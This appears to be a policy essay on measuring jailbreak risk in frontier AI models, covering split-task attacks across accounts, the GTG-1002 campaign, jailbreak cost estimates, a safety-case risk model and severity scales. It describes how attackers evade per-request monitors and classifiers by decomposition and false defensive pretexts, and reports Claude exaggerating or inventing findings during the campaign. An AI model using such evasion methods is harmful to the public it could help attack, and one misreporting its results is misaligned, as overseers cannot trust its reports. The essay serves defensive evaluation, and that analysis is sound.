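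Training on harmful answers worked better than training on harmless ones, so Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that safeguards reduce uplift without removing it. The attack also requires skills and computing power that a lone novice probably lacks. But someone who has them could publish the trained model, and classifiers and account bans would not affect anyone who downloaded it, as with stolen weights.

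### Monitoring across conversations

Most of these attacks succeed because the safeguards judge one request at a time. A developer can instead look at many requests together, as Brown and colleagues did in 2025. They scored detectors by how often each one ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard safety filter scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the attacks raised those scores to 0.89 and 0.76. When the researchers instead kept each user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model read them together, the score for detecting split tasks rose from 0.71 to 0.86. This gain is useful, but attackers could still cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless questions, and the method assumes that the developer can tell which requests come from the same person.

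In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack for hacking exercises in which a weaker model divides the work among stronger agents, each in a separate account. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but 37% to 40% of them this way. A standard monitor caught the attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

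Their defence uses a standard monitor to give each request a suspicion score, then groups the request with similar ones from all other users. When the scores in a group add up to enough, a language model reads the most suspicious requests and decides whether they belong to one campaign. In simulated traffic, this caught attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitoring and added almost no delay for 99% of requests. After two months of red teaming, the researchers found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt in different accounts. However, the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and their largest test had only a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, a much lower ratio than a popular product would have.

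Monitoring also has a limit that better engineering can't remove. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, compare two situations in which a developer receives identical requests from identical accounts. In one, three strangers each want one piece of information. In the other, one person controls all three accounts and combines the answers. The developer's records are the same in both, so a monitor that relies on them must either let the attacker through or refuse the three strangers as well.

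Sun and colleagues collected 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of help. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten monitoring policies they tried either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much. On types of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second. Sun and colleagues also ran an adapted version of *TwinGate* (2026), a defence that other researchers had built to catch split tasks in traffic without user identities.

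These results are bleak, but they concern tasks that Sun and colleagues chose because each piece was harmless enough to allow. They don't show how many dangerous biology tasks can be split this way. Anthropic describes the limits it enforces in biology as "quite broad", which should leave attackers fewer harmless pieces to collect, though it also somewhat hinders legitimate scientists. An attacker also has to maintain accounts that the company can't link to each other. Sun and colleagues suggest making that harder by checking identities or making new accounts costly.

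Anthropic's use of monitoring weakens the reply somewhat. In May 2025 it listed more powerful classifiers, run after the event, among its ASL-3 protections to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had given them less emphasis because it hadn't found them "actionable enough to prioritize". Those classifiers looked for jailbreaks, and the company may well search for split tasks by other means, but outsiders can't give it much credit for that without test results.

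### GTG-1002 and attacks on computer systems

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest real case of a split task, a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main decisions.

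The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude did them without seeing the wider purpose. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. They could do that quickly, for instance by trying a stolen password.

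The published account doesn't settle whether the group needed a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calls what the group did "jailbreaking" in its shorter summary, but it doesn't call the method universal or report testing it on a set list of requests. Nothing shows that the group had a universal jailbreak by the strict bounty definitions. It may have had something close by the looser wording that Anthropic adopted in 2026, a method that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors", since it used the same false story and the same software for about 30 targets and every stage of the attack. A good red team looking for universal cyber jailbreaks might have found the method. Whatever the method is called, the case shows that the attackers could do serious damage by making each request look acceptable.

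The incident also gives some support to monitoring. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. At its peak the group was sending several requests a second, faster than any human hacker could. But some of the break-ins had succeeded before detection, and a more patient group could have been less conspicuous. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers for cyber misuse and starting work on earlier detection of such attacks.

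GTG-1002 was not a failure of the ASL-3 protections, because Anthropic wrote the standard for biological weapons and its 2025 measures explicitly excluded other fields. That defense is weaker now that Anthropic has applied the standard to cybersecurity too, in defending Fable 5. In one part of the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude found a flaw, wrote an exploit for it and began exploring the target's systems in one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. An attacker working that fast doesn't need a jailbreak that keeps working for months, and could finish before a company that repairs jailbreaks within days noticed anything wrong.

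## The case for measuring what a jailbreak costs

Skilled testers usually find a universal jailbreak eventually, whether it takes ten minutes or a month. On this view, developers and governments would learn more from how much time, skill or money the search took than from whether it succeeded. OpenAI comes close to this position in the safety report it released with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

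### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best evidence for measuring what a jailbreak costs comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a method that works across a range of malicious requests, which is a looser requirement than the bounty rule of ten answers out of ten. But according to AISI, the jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given it. Anthropic hopes that universal jailbreaks will make a model's answers worse. That may be true of the ones it has seen, but developers in general can't rely on it.

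AISI also records how long its experts take, and two tests of biological safeguards show why. AISI tested two unnamed systems released six months apart. On one, an expert took only 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the other, an expert took more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. A yes-or-no test would give both systems the same result, although one took about 40 times as long to break.

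The 40-fold difference is easy to overinterpret because the ten minutes were spent looking up and applying a publicly known weakness, while the seven hours included discovering one. Without the public weakness, the first system might have taken an hour or a day. AISI was also measuring how often the models complied, and it warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk because an answer can be wrong or beyond a novice's understanding. Still, an attacker who could only copy known methods would have got into one system and probably not the other, which is a real improvement.

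AISI also found that the same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological requests than for other harmful requests, because developers build some protections for one field only. Even within a single field, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Models that anyone can download were quick to break, since an attacker can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work developers had done on their defences. More capable models were not noticeably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. An estimate of the effort a jailbreak takes is therefore of little use unless it specifies the field and the kind of access it applies to.

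Later tests of OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse gave similar results. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. It produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI kept AISI from checking the final safeguards. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and AISI had no estimate of how long it would take to break the final ones.

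AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then tried to fix. OpenAI says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each of them by launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Unlike real attackers, AISI's testers could read the exact text of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they learned immediately whether a classifier had flagged a request.

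OpenAI has since published a different kind of figure, a refusal rate, for its newer flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family. OpenAI also claims in Astra's safety report that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better over longer tasks. This is good news, but a refusal rate can't be converted into a cost because, like the success rate in Anthropic's automated test, it doesn't show whether one method accounts for most of the successful jailbreaks.

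### A price in dollars

AISI's December report doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't use it to compare developers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, set out to make that comparison possible by estimating the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for named models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July post, explains the approach. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that automatically recombines them into new attacks. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions, in fields that included chemical, biological and cyber attacks. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and calculated what an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

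xAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. FAR.AI estimated that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field it tested, and that $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, at least 240 times the price for Grok.

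These results are more useful than four yes-or-no answers, but the low prices are much better evidence than the high ones. If a toolkit built from known techniques can break Grok for $58, an attacker can probably do the same for about that much. FAR.AI notes that anyone could find some of the parts in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary search. If the toolkit fails against Fable 5, an attacker with different ideas might still succeed for less than $14,000. So for the two strongest models, FAR.AI has reported only that it found no jailbreak and an estimate of how thoroughly it looked.

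FAR.AI acknowledges much of this. It tested a representative set of attacks, deliberately held some back, and describes the leaderboard as a floor, not a certificate of safety. Its prices assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The prices also reflect how hard an attack is to find with this toolkit, which may differ greatly from what someone would charge for one.

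Two estimates of the cost of jailbreaking GPT-5.6 differ widely. AISI's experts often found a universal cyber jailbreak within hours. At the $520 an hour that Anthropic expected its bounty to pay, an eight-hour day of this work would cost about $4,200, less than a third of FAR.AI's lower limit. The comparison is rough because AISI had inside information and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI found. But it suggests that hiring one skilled person may be cheaper than running a large automated search against the best-defended models.

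FAR.AI also argues that the price of jailbreaking the cheapest model matters most, because an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. If so, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards protect the public less than their own results suggest, as long as another company's model can be jailbroken for $58 and gives similar help. But an attacker who needs the most capable model can't replace it with a less capable one, and FAR.AI did not measure how useful the jailbroken models' answers would be to a real attacker.

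### Turning effort into risk

AISI and FAR.AI can show that one model takes more effort to break than another, but someone still has to decide how much effort is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

A month later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposed a way to do it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

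The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of what the novice would ask. Red teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person has gotten answered after a given amount of time. It grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unguarded model's answer. Red teamers can take the requests in any order, split them into parts, and use other AI models. The measurement therefore covers narrow jailbreaks and decomposition as well as universal jailbreaks. This addresses much of the objection that an attacker may not need a universal jailbreak.

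Account bans need separate treatment, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open, tells the red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer then combines everyone's results into E(r), the total time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get *r* answers.

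The next step is to work out what this delay does to the novice's chances. Experts estimate p_pre(t), the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time *t* on the project with an unguarded model, and Q, the number of requests the novice makes per day. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice with the guarded model would make the same requests in the same order, but reach each point later:

p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )

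How much the delay helps depends on how long people are willing to persist. If f(t) is the distribution of the time that would-be attackers will invest, *a* is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this for a world with the guarded model and for one without it. The difference is the model's uplift, and the developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold set in advance.

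To illustrate the formulas, suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use two a day. The novice has a one-in-ten chance of success after getting all 100 and no chance before then. With an unguarded model, the project takes 50 days. With a guarded model, it takes 150 days if each question needs a new jailbreak that takes a day to find, but 55 days if the novice spends five days finding a universal jailbreak. Without any AI system, the novice would need 200 days to have the same chance of success.

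| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who would persist that long | Attempts that succeed | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 200 | 5% | 0.5% | None |
| Unguarded model | 50 | 40% | 4.0% | 3.5 points |
| Guarded model, new jailbreak for each question | 150 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| Guarded model, universal jailbreak | 55 | 38% | 3.8% | 3.3 points |

In this example, the universal jailbreak cancels almost all the benefit of the safeguards, which is why Anthropic worries about universal jailbreaks most. But the result depends on how long each jailbreak takes to find. If each narrow jailbreak took an hour instead of a day, the novice would need only about 12 extra working days, and a system with no universal jailbreak would be nearly as dangerous as an unguarded one. If instead the universal jailbreak took 100 days to find, it would help a lone attacker no more than the narrow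 ones do.

OpenAI also cites the attacker's costs to explain why it concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Serious hacking help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI says that if each one needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's cost "increases exponentially". This is true if one failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. Someone who gets past the safeguards half the time at each step would need about a thousand runs to complete ten steps without a failure. But if they can retry just the failed step, they need about twenty tries in total, and hackers can often save their progress. OpenAI's argument therefore depends heavily on its monitors and account bans, which make failures harder to recover from.

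Clymer and colleagues also simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that made the guarded model behave like an unguarded one. Novices who had already started would progress faster, and the yearly risk would climb before settling at a higher level. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that had promised to act within one month would have time to repair its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. But the simulation assumes that the release wouldn't change how many people make an attempt, which is doubtful because a free method that anyone can copy might attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

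The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people try to cause a catastrophe each year and how long they would keep trying, with few past cases to learn from. The model is more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for deciding whether either is good enough. An error in the number of attempts or the damage changes both estimates by the same factor, so it can't change which is higher, but it can easily move an estimate across the threshold.

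Clymer and colleagues also accept that the method is hard to apply when a few requests can cause significant harm, or when the harm comes too quickly for the developer to respond. Some cyberattacks fit that description, as does the case of an expert stuck on a single question. Measuring cost therefore doesn't help in the cases where the standard was already weakest.

### Whose hours, and for how long

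Measuring a red team's effort is useful only if it helps a developer estimate an attacker's. Experts are much faster than novices, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But real attackers may be more numerous and more patient than any red team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends compensating for this by giving red teamers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening them to make the system easier to attack. AISI's inside access to GPT-5.6 had much the same effect. A figure of a few hours under those conditions is deliberately pessimistic, and it is not directly comparable with the hours a tester spends attacking an ordinary account.

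Red teamers' motivation also matters, because a half-hearted effort will make any system look harder to break than it is. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying red teamers for success, replacing contractors who do much worse than the others, and making sure that none of them own shares in the company or would gain from the model's release. They also advise a developer not to train its safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through repairs it would make anyway, because the safeguards might then work only against those testers.

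The larger difficulty is that only one person has to do the full work of discovering a jailbreak. AISI's jailbreak took ten minutes because someone else had already found the weakness and made it public, and after that anyone could find it with an internet search. The time discovery takes still matters, because it affects how soon somebody will find a jailbreak, but so does the number of people looking, including hobbyists with no interest in weapons. Seven hours of work is little for a large online community, even if it is a lot for one teenager.

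Clymer and colleagues deal with this by measuring the cost continuously. Their red team keeps working after the model's release and may search public forums or buy jailbreaks on black markets, with the budget a novice would have. The developer also buys jailbreaks if their price falls to what a novice might pay. Each public jailbreak lowers the measured cost to almost nothing, and each repair raises it again. Anthropic's estimate of how often a public universal jailbreak would be available is in effect a forecast of how often the cost would be that low.

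Automation is likely to reduce the cost further. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours on high-end processors to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost $700,000, fifty times FAR.AI's lower limit, so few attackers could copy the search today. But the best attack it found did almost no damage to the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises, when jailbroken and 83.6% when not. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

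Defenders can use automation too, and OpenAI probably gained more from this search than an attacker would have. But attackers will be able to afford larger searches as computing gets cheaper and models get better at designing attacks. A 2026 estimate of what a jailbreak costs may be badly out of date a year later, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

Some attackers could afford today's prices. FAR.AI's $14,000 is less than half the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues set as the upper limit for a novice's funds, and a state-backed group like GTG-1002 could easily pay it. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, lists known attacks that a model should withstand rather than setting a minimum price. Other developers already defend against all of these attacks. The standard is a sensible minimum for Grok and Gemini, but it doesn't show whether $14,000 is enough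 for Fable 5.

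## The case for grading each jailbreak by its severity

The price of a jailbreak doesn't show what the attacker gains from it. An expensive jailbreak might unlock only what a weaker model provides freely, while a cheap one might unlock a single ability that does great harm. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic considered narrow, and the two had no agreed way to describe its severity. Anthropic has since proposed scoring the severity of each jailbreak on four factors, one of which is universality.

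### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the less guarded version. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control order. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

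Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Officials had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared. A US official confirmed that the order existed, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said that the order resulted from a misunderstanding and that officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

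On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. At that point Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. As far as anyone had reported, the model had met the standard throughout, yet the government had restricted it. Either officials didn't accept the standard or they doubted Anthropic's reading of the bypass.

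In its defence, Anthropic tested less capable models on the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the hacking ability that sets Mythos 5 apart.

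This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the method. A tester who already knows that a piece of code contains a flaw can more easily get a model to find it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or what hints it received. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened if someone had used the same method to look for much harder vulnerabilities, which is presumably what a government would worry about.

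Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on the technique. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Since Anthropic thought the bypass gave attackers nothing new, programmers were having more harmless requests blocked by a fix that, by Anthropic's own account, prevented very little harm.

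### What outsiders made of the safeguards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This judgment is striking because CAISI is part of the department that had issued the order. But the public has only Anthropic's paraphrase of it, without any results that would let outsiders judge how hard CAISI tried.

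Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was "minor" at most and calls the US response outsized, though it admits to knowing very little about the specifics. It reports that Amazon's researchers did little more than reword a request to sound defensive. If so, the method took almost no skill, which makes the bypass look more embarrassing for Anthropic but its results no more dangerous. FAR.AI's automated search, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, would have missed a narrow bypass like Amazon's because it counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a field.

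Anthropic also disputed a separate claim by Pliny, a tester known for publicly jailbreaking AI models, who said he had got past Fable 5's restrictions. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had beaten its strongest safeguards to get dangerous content. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic argued that Pliny had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard high-risk fields. It said that some of the answers he posted had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

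The first part of this denial depends on what "jailbreak" means. Most people would call talking a model out of a refusal a jailbreak, even if a classifier would have stopped anything worse. The second part is stronger, because an answer that anyone can look up doesn't help an attacker. But outsiders can't easily check which model wrote an answer. Anthropic passes requests that Fable 5's classifiers block to Opus 4.8, so a tester can receive a reply from the weaker model, and only Anthropic has the records to prove it.

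### The safety margin and the three classes of jailbreak

To explain why it considered the Amazon bypass minor, Anthropic described how it sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network, are also the daily work of security testers, and are legitimate only with the client's permission. Low-risk dual uses mostly help defenders, and include finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse prohibited requests, and to refuse high-risk ones until Anthropic can better recognize legitimate professionals.

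Classifiers make mistakes near any line between allowed and blocked requests, so Anthropic sets them to block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls this buffer the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes a harmful but ambiguous one less likely to be allowed. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

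Anthropic's three classes of jailbreak (minor, narrow harmful and universal) depend on this margin. A minor jailbreak unblocks only behaviour in the margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area next to it, whereas narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks unblock behaviour that Anthropic seriously wants to prevent. Anthropic expects testers to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. As of 30 June, it had classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

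A wider safety margin makes minor jailbreaks more common. Suppose one developer blocks only the 100 most dangerous kinds of request, and another blocks those plus 900 kinds that are probably harmless. If testers get past one block in fifty, they will find two bypasses in the first developer's model and twenty in the second's. The second model is no easier to misuse, and probably harder, because a dangerous request must be changed more before it looks safe. A government that treated every bypass as a failure would give developers a reason to shrink their margins. This seems to me the most persuasive argument for grading, and it applies whether or not Anthropic was right about Amazon's report.

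The classes can still be hard to apply. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk, but writing exploits is on Anthropic's high-risk list, and Anthropic says it blocks models from generating them automatically. Judged by the type of request, the code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers looks like the product of a narrow harmful jailbreak. Anthropic called the bypass minor because weaker models could write the same code, and the severity scale makes this comparison with existing tools explicit.

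### The draft severity scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other security partners. Software companies already use a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate the severity of software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers the proposal significant because AI companies are reaching a conclusion that people who manage software flaws reached years ago.

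The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the step were a factor of three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
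- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted tester keeps confidential, gets 0.

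Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself to need a response, if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix, or if it becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

Adding scores makes sense on a scale like this, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities they stand for. A jailbreak that gives an attacker twice as much help on twice as many targets is then roughly four times as bad. However, Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit", and a score of zero has different effects on different axes. A breadth score of zero adds nothing to the total, but a capability gain score of zero ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated informational however broad or easy to use it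 is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In all three versions of the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it, so the jailbreak gives the attacker a new capability and gets a more severe rating. The third is set today, when everyone knows about the flaw and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak then adds no capability and is rated CJS-0, although the model has done essentially the same thing.

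A universal jailbreak can therefore get the lowest rating. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives "Do Anything Now" as an example of a universal jailbreak. This prompt from ChatGPT's early days made the model answer almost any restricted question, and anyone could find and use it. But the model was weak by current standards, and a similar jailbreak of an equally weak model today would probably score zero for capability gain.

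A narrow jailbreak, by contrast, can be severe. If someone got Fable 5 to find an unknown critical flaw in software that banks and hospitals rely on, the breadth score might be 0, but reviewers could still raise the severity level because of that one output. Anthropic says they could do so even if the technique were unreliable. Under the universal-jailbreak standard, the developer could still report that no universal jailbreak had been found. The reviewers' discretion also qualifies Anthropic's remark, a few days earlier, that narrow harmful jailbreaks are typically of low to moderate severity.

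AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are dangerous, and cites the order against Fable 5 as an example. The order is a poor example because it shows what officials feared, not what the jailbreak could do. Grading a jailbreak on the severity scale at least calls for evidence of what it can do.

### Who does the scoring, and against which tools

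The draft doesn't name anyone to settle disagreements between a developer and an outsider about a score. The floor rule stops a company from arguing for a lower severity level, but only after someone has assigned the four scores. If the company scores the capability gain at zero, the jailbreak has no severity level to lower. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the bypass would have scored roughly zero on capability gain, and Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion it reached without a scale.

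The scale adds a claim that others can check. CAISI could give the same code to the same eight models, with the same instructions, and see whether they find the flaws. It could also try Amazon's technique on harder code, which would address the main gap in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic has promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. Keeping those promises would make independent scoring possible, but if Anthropic also decides which jailbreaks are significant, it still controls much of what the testers see.

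Choosing the baseline is harder. Anthropic compares a jailbroken model with scanners, public hacking tools and other widely available resources, including other companies' models. Measuring what an attacker gains seems sensible, since fixing a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new only inconveniences legitimate users. But the comparison makes one company's ratings depend on other companies' safeguards. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak's rating could drop from critical to informational, even though attackers as a group would be better off.

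The overall danger could rise even if every developer truthfully reported that its own jailbreaks added little because other developers' models offered the same help. The severity scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but much less useful for deciding whether the combined help from all these models is acceptable. A government restricting a model may care more about the combined help.

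Discoverability has a smaller problem. Under the draft's wording, a technique that a tester found in an afternoon might score 0 if the tester reported it privately and told no one else, even though someone else could presumably find it just as quickly. Anthropic itself has called it plausible that a lone attacker might discover a jailbreak in secret, so a tester's silence is a weak reason to rate a jailbreak as less dangerous.

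### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic has started to use its draft framework in a HackerOne programme where security researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, describes how the programme uses the framework to measure what each reported technique can do. The blog also notes that OpenAI's general bug bounty for ChatGPT still doesn't accept jailbreaks.

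In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It rates a jailbreak's severity by capability gain and scope, and its likelihood by ease of deployment and ease of discovery, scoring each of the four from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft framework strikingly similar, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's.

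| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual steering by someone highly skilled | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
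| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum's framework sets a much lower bar for its maximum scope score than the original standard set for universality. A jailbreak that helps with two unrelated kinds of attack gets the maximum, the same as one that works on every harmful request in the field. The strict bounty rules would count only the second as universal, while the Forum's framework can separate the two only by its other factors.

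The discovery score improves on Anthropic's draft because it measures the money, access and equipment an attacker would need and doesn't reward testers for staying silent. The capability score is less clear, because its top mark is based on a comparison with the same model unguarded and its bottom mark on a comparison with everything else on the market. A jailbreak that completely removed the safeguards from a mediocre model would seem to qualify for both. Tom's Hardware reports that a jailbreak offering nothing beyond existing tools has no meaning within the system, so this one would presumably score zero. The Forum also stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, only that it should be handled under ordinary policies and security ratings.

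The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks. It would help if several companies scored the same jailbreaks separately and published how often they agreed, since a common scale is of little use if companies give the same jailbreak different scores.

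### Why the scale fits biology less well

Both frameworks cover only cybersecurity, and applying them to biology would require changing more than the examples. Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak high on capability gain when it helps experts as well as novices. In biology, the attacker Anthropic worries about most is a novice with some technical training. An answer that got such a person through a difficult step but gave a virologist no new information could score low on capability gain, the axis that matters most.

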